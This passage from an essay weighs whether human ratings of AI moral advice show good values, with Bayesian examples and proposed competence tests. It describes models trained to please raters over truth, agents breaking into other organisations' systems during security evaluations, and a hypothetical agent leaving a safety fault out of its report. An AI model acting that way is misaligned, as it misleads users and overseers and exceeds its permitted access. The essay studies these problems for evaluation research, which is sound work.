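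Oh and Demberg note that training on human feedback has led models to prefer answers that appeal to evaluators over truthful ones. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* cites two further problems from a 2023 review by Casper, Davies and colleagues. People are bad at judging performance on difficult tasks, so they may reward mistakes. And a model can behave badly in use even if every reward it received was correct. For example, a hiring system might learn from feedback not to mark down an applicant for attending a women's college, but that feedback would not settle whether it should choose a less experienced woman over a more experienced man in a workplace with few women.

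How much a good rating should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the rating would be if the model's values were not good. Suppose a model is either aligned or merely pleasing, and each has a 50% chance of being true. An aligned model has a 0.9 probability of getting a good rating, and a merely pleasing one has a 0.8 probability. After a good rating,

probability of alignment = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%

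If an aligned model has a 0.9 probability of a good rating and a merely pleasing model has a 0.8 probability, a good rating raises the probability of alignment by only three percentage points, from 50% to 53%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of 0.9 to 0.8, called the likelihood ratio, which is 1.125. If a merely pleasing model had only a 0.3 probability of a good rating, the ratio would be 3 and the probability of alignment would rise to 75%.

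Ten independent good ratings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise the probability of alignment from 50% to about 76%. Repeating the study would raise it less because the ratings would not be independent. A model that has learned to please one panel will probably please the next for the same reason. A bad rating would be more informative than a good one. With the same numbers, it has a probability of 0.1 for an aligned model and 0.2 for one that has learned to please, so it would lower the probability of alignment from 50% to 33%.

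The example leaves out models that handle moral questions badly, as almost every program did before 2020. If the three kinds of model are equally likely at first, a good rating changes the probabilities like this:

| Kind of model | Before | Chance of a good rating | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 33% | 0.9 | 50% |
| Merely pleasing | 33% | 0.8 | 44% |
| Bad at moral questions | 33% | 0.1 | 6% |

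Beating humans in ratings nearly rules out incompetence, which is the strongest reason to treat the ratings as evidence of alignment. The ratings hardly help to choose between the other two possibilities.

All these probabilities are invented, and someone who trusts the training could reasonably use a lower figure for the merely pleasing model. People usually approve of honesty and kindness, so a model can win approval consistently by being honest and kind. Children learn much of their morality from praise and blame, and nobody concludes from this that adults' values are fake. Training on human feedback has also been effective at stopping models from producing bigoted text. So training a model this way is not evidence that its values are bad.

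But raters can prefer advice that reflects worse values, and ratings are least useful when they do. Cheng and colleagues, for example, found in their work on sycophancy that people preferred the reply that excused them. To lower the 0.8, researchers would need to test the model in situations where raters would dislike the right answer.

### Advice to a stranger and conduct under pressure

When a model answers a letter to an advice columnist, the letter has already described the moral problem. The model writes one reply to a stranger, gains nothing from recommending the easier course, and never has to carry out its own advice. But an AI agent has a task to finish, such as writing software or managing someone's email. The quickest way to finish it may be morally wrong, and probably nobody will point this out.

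Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers on models' ethical competence published between 2020 and mid-2025. Of these, 66 used fixed test cases and two let a model act in a changing scenario. With one possible exception, all the papers made the task easier by presenting cases in which somebody had already picked out the morally important facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing "99% of the work on behalf of the model". Their count may understate the amount of research on how models act, because they excluded some papers that were narrowly about alignment.

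In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security evaluations, though these were not the models people had rated for moral advice.

A model's advice and conduct may still be related. An agent built on a language model chooses its actions by generating text, much as a chatbot writes a letter, so it can in principle draw on the same moral considerations. Researchers could test whether it does so without being asked by having the same model give advice in one trial and act in another. In the first, it would advise an engineer whose manager wants her to leave a safety fault out of a report. In the second, it would write such a report for the manager from a long file that mentions the fault on one page. If it told the engineer to disclose the fault but left it out of its own report, its good advice would have been a poor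 guide to its conduct.

People are inconsistent in this way too, but we can still treat their advice as a clue to their character because we know a lot about how advice and behaviour go together in humans. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, and each new version may differ from the last.

### Whose values the ratings reflect

A model that acted exactly as its raters wished might still not have good values, because the raters could be wrong. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes a hypothetical society in which most people think it right to endanger the old to protect the young, perhaps because their culture glorifies youth. A model that agreed with them would score well there, but someone who reasonably held the opposite view would have no reason to take that score as evidence of good values, however many people contributed to it.

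One answer is that alignment requires values that people find acceptable, even if they aren't correct, and that wide approval is a sign of acceptability. This has some merit, since people often accept the result of an election they lost because they think the procedure was fair. But voters in a referendum on whether a history of drug abuse should lower a patient's place on the transplant list can debate the policy beforehand and know what their vote means. Raters who judge replies to letters have no such debate, and they have not been asked whether the model should decide anything for other people.

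A single score also hides the disagreements behind it. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public documents, calls this "moral compression", which means converting many conflicting moral views into a principle, label or number that developers can use. It adds that a company's judgments often enter earlier, when its staff choose the principles and thresholds. Researchers who compare models with humans make similar choices when they decide which letters to use and what to ask about the replies.

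Snoswell and colleagues propose asking whether a model is reasonable instead of whether people agree with it. A reasonable adviser reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This standard suits disputed questions better than an average rating, because two reasonable advisers can disagree. It still depends on particular people's values, though less so, because somebody has to decide where the acceptable range ends. Ratings of single replies give some evidence about the first two requirements but can't test whether a model treats similar cases alike.

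### Tests of competence

A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues, including May and researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes better tests. It distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," May told UAB Reporter. The distinction comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky separated what speakers know about their language from how they use it on a given occasion (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*). We usually explain good performance in humans by competence, but good performance in a language model might have another cause.

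A model is trained on an enormous amount of human moral argument, including the standard dilemmas and what philosophers have written about them, so it may reproduce a good answer without working anything out. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. They want to test models on questions that can't have appeared in the training data and that a model would get wrong by matching familiar patterns. In one of their examples, artificial insemination makes a father his child's half-brother. A model that relied on surface resemblance might condemn the arrangement as incest, although no relatives have had sex.

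They also recommend putting the same case to a model in several wordings and formats. In research they cite, models sometimes gave opposite answers to identical questions when allowed to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list. A third kind of test changes one fact at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, so adding that fact should change the model's verdict, while moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should not. *Position* (2026) argues that most evaluations neglect whether a model applies moral principles correctly in context, and more often test whether it shares people's broad priorities, such as honesty.

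The same method could show whether a model's verdicts are based on the reasons it gives. Suppose a model tells a man he must repay his sister because she is short of money. In a new conversation, the researchers say she is rich. If the model gives the same verdict but now says he must repay her because he promised, the first reason may have made no difference. But either reason may also have been enough by itself, so researchers would have to vary the promise as well. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, including seven that used some form of moral Turing test, and none checked whether models' verdicts were based on their justifications.

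Reading the notes that a model writes before answering is not a reliable way to check its alignment. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) points out that companies increasingly encrypt these notes and instead publish summaries that can misrepresent them. Even full notes may justify a biased answer without mentioning the bias.

The last difficulty that Haas and colleagues raise has no technical solution. May describes it as variation in moral norms between cultures, which may require culturally specific tests. Freire and colleagues instead take it to be one model's ability to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. If that is right, the inference from ratings to good values has a further weakness, because it works only if the model has one stable set of values.

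May does not think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. Zhu and Lazar view models' moral reasoning more favourably, but they leave open how performance relates to genuine competence. Haas and colleagues argue that competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well across many situations. Passing tests of competence would be better evidence of alignment than high ratings are, because a model that only imitates good answers should fail such tests more often than one that responds to the relevant facts. If an aligned model passed with a probability of 0.8 and one that merely gives pleasing answers passed with a probability of 0.3, a pass would raise a 50% chance of alignment to about 73%. That advantage would shrink if developers began training models on the tests. A model could also pass every test in conversation and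 still act badly, so researchers would need to watch what it does when carrying out tasks as well.
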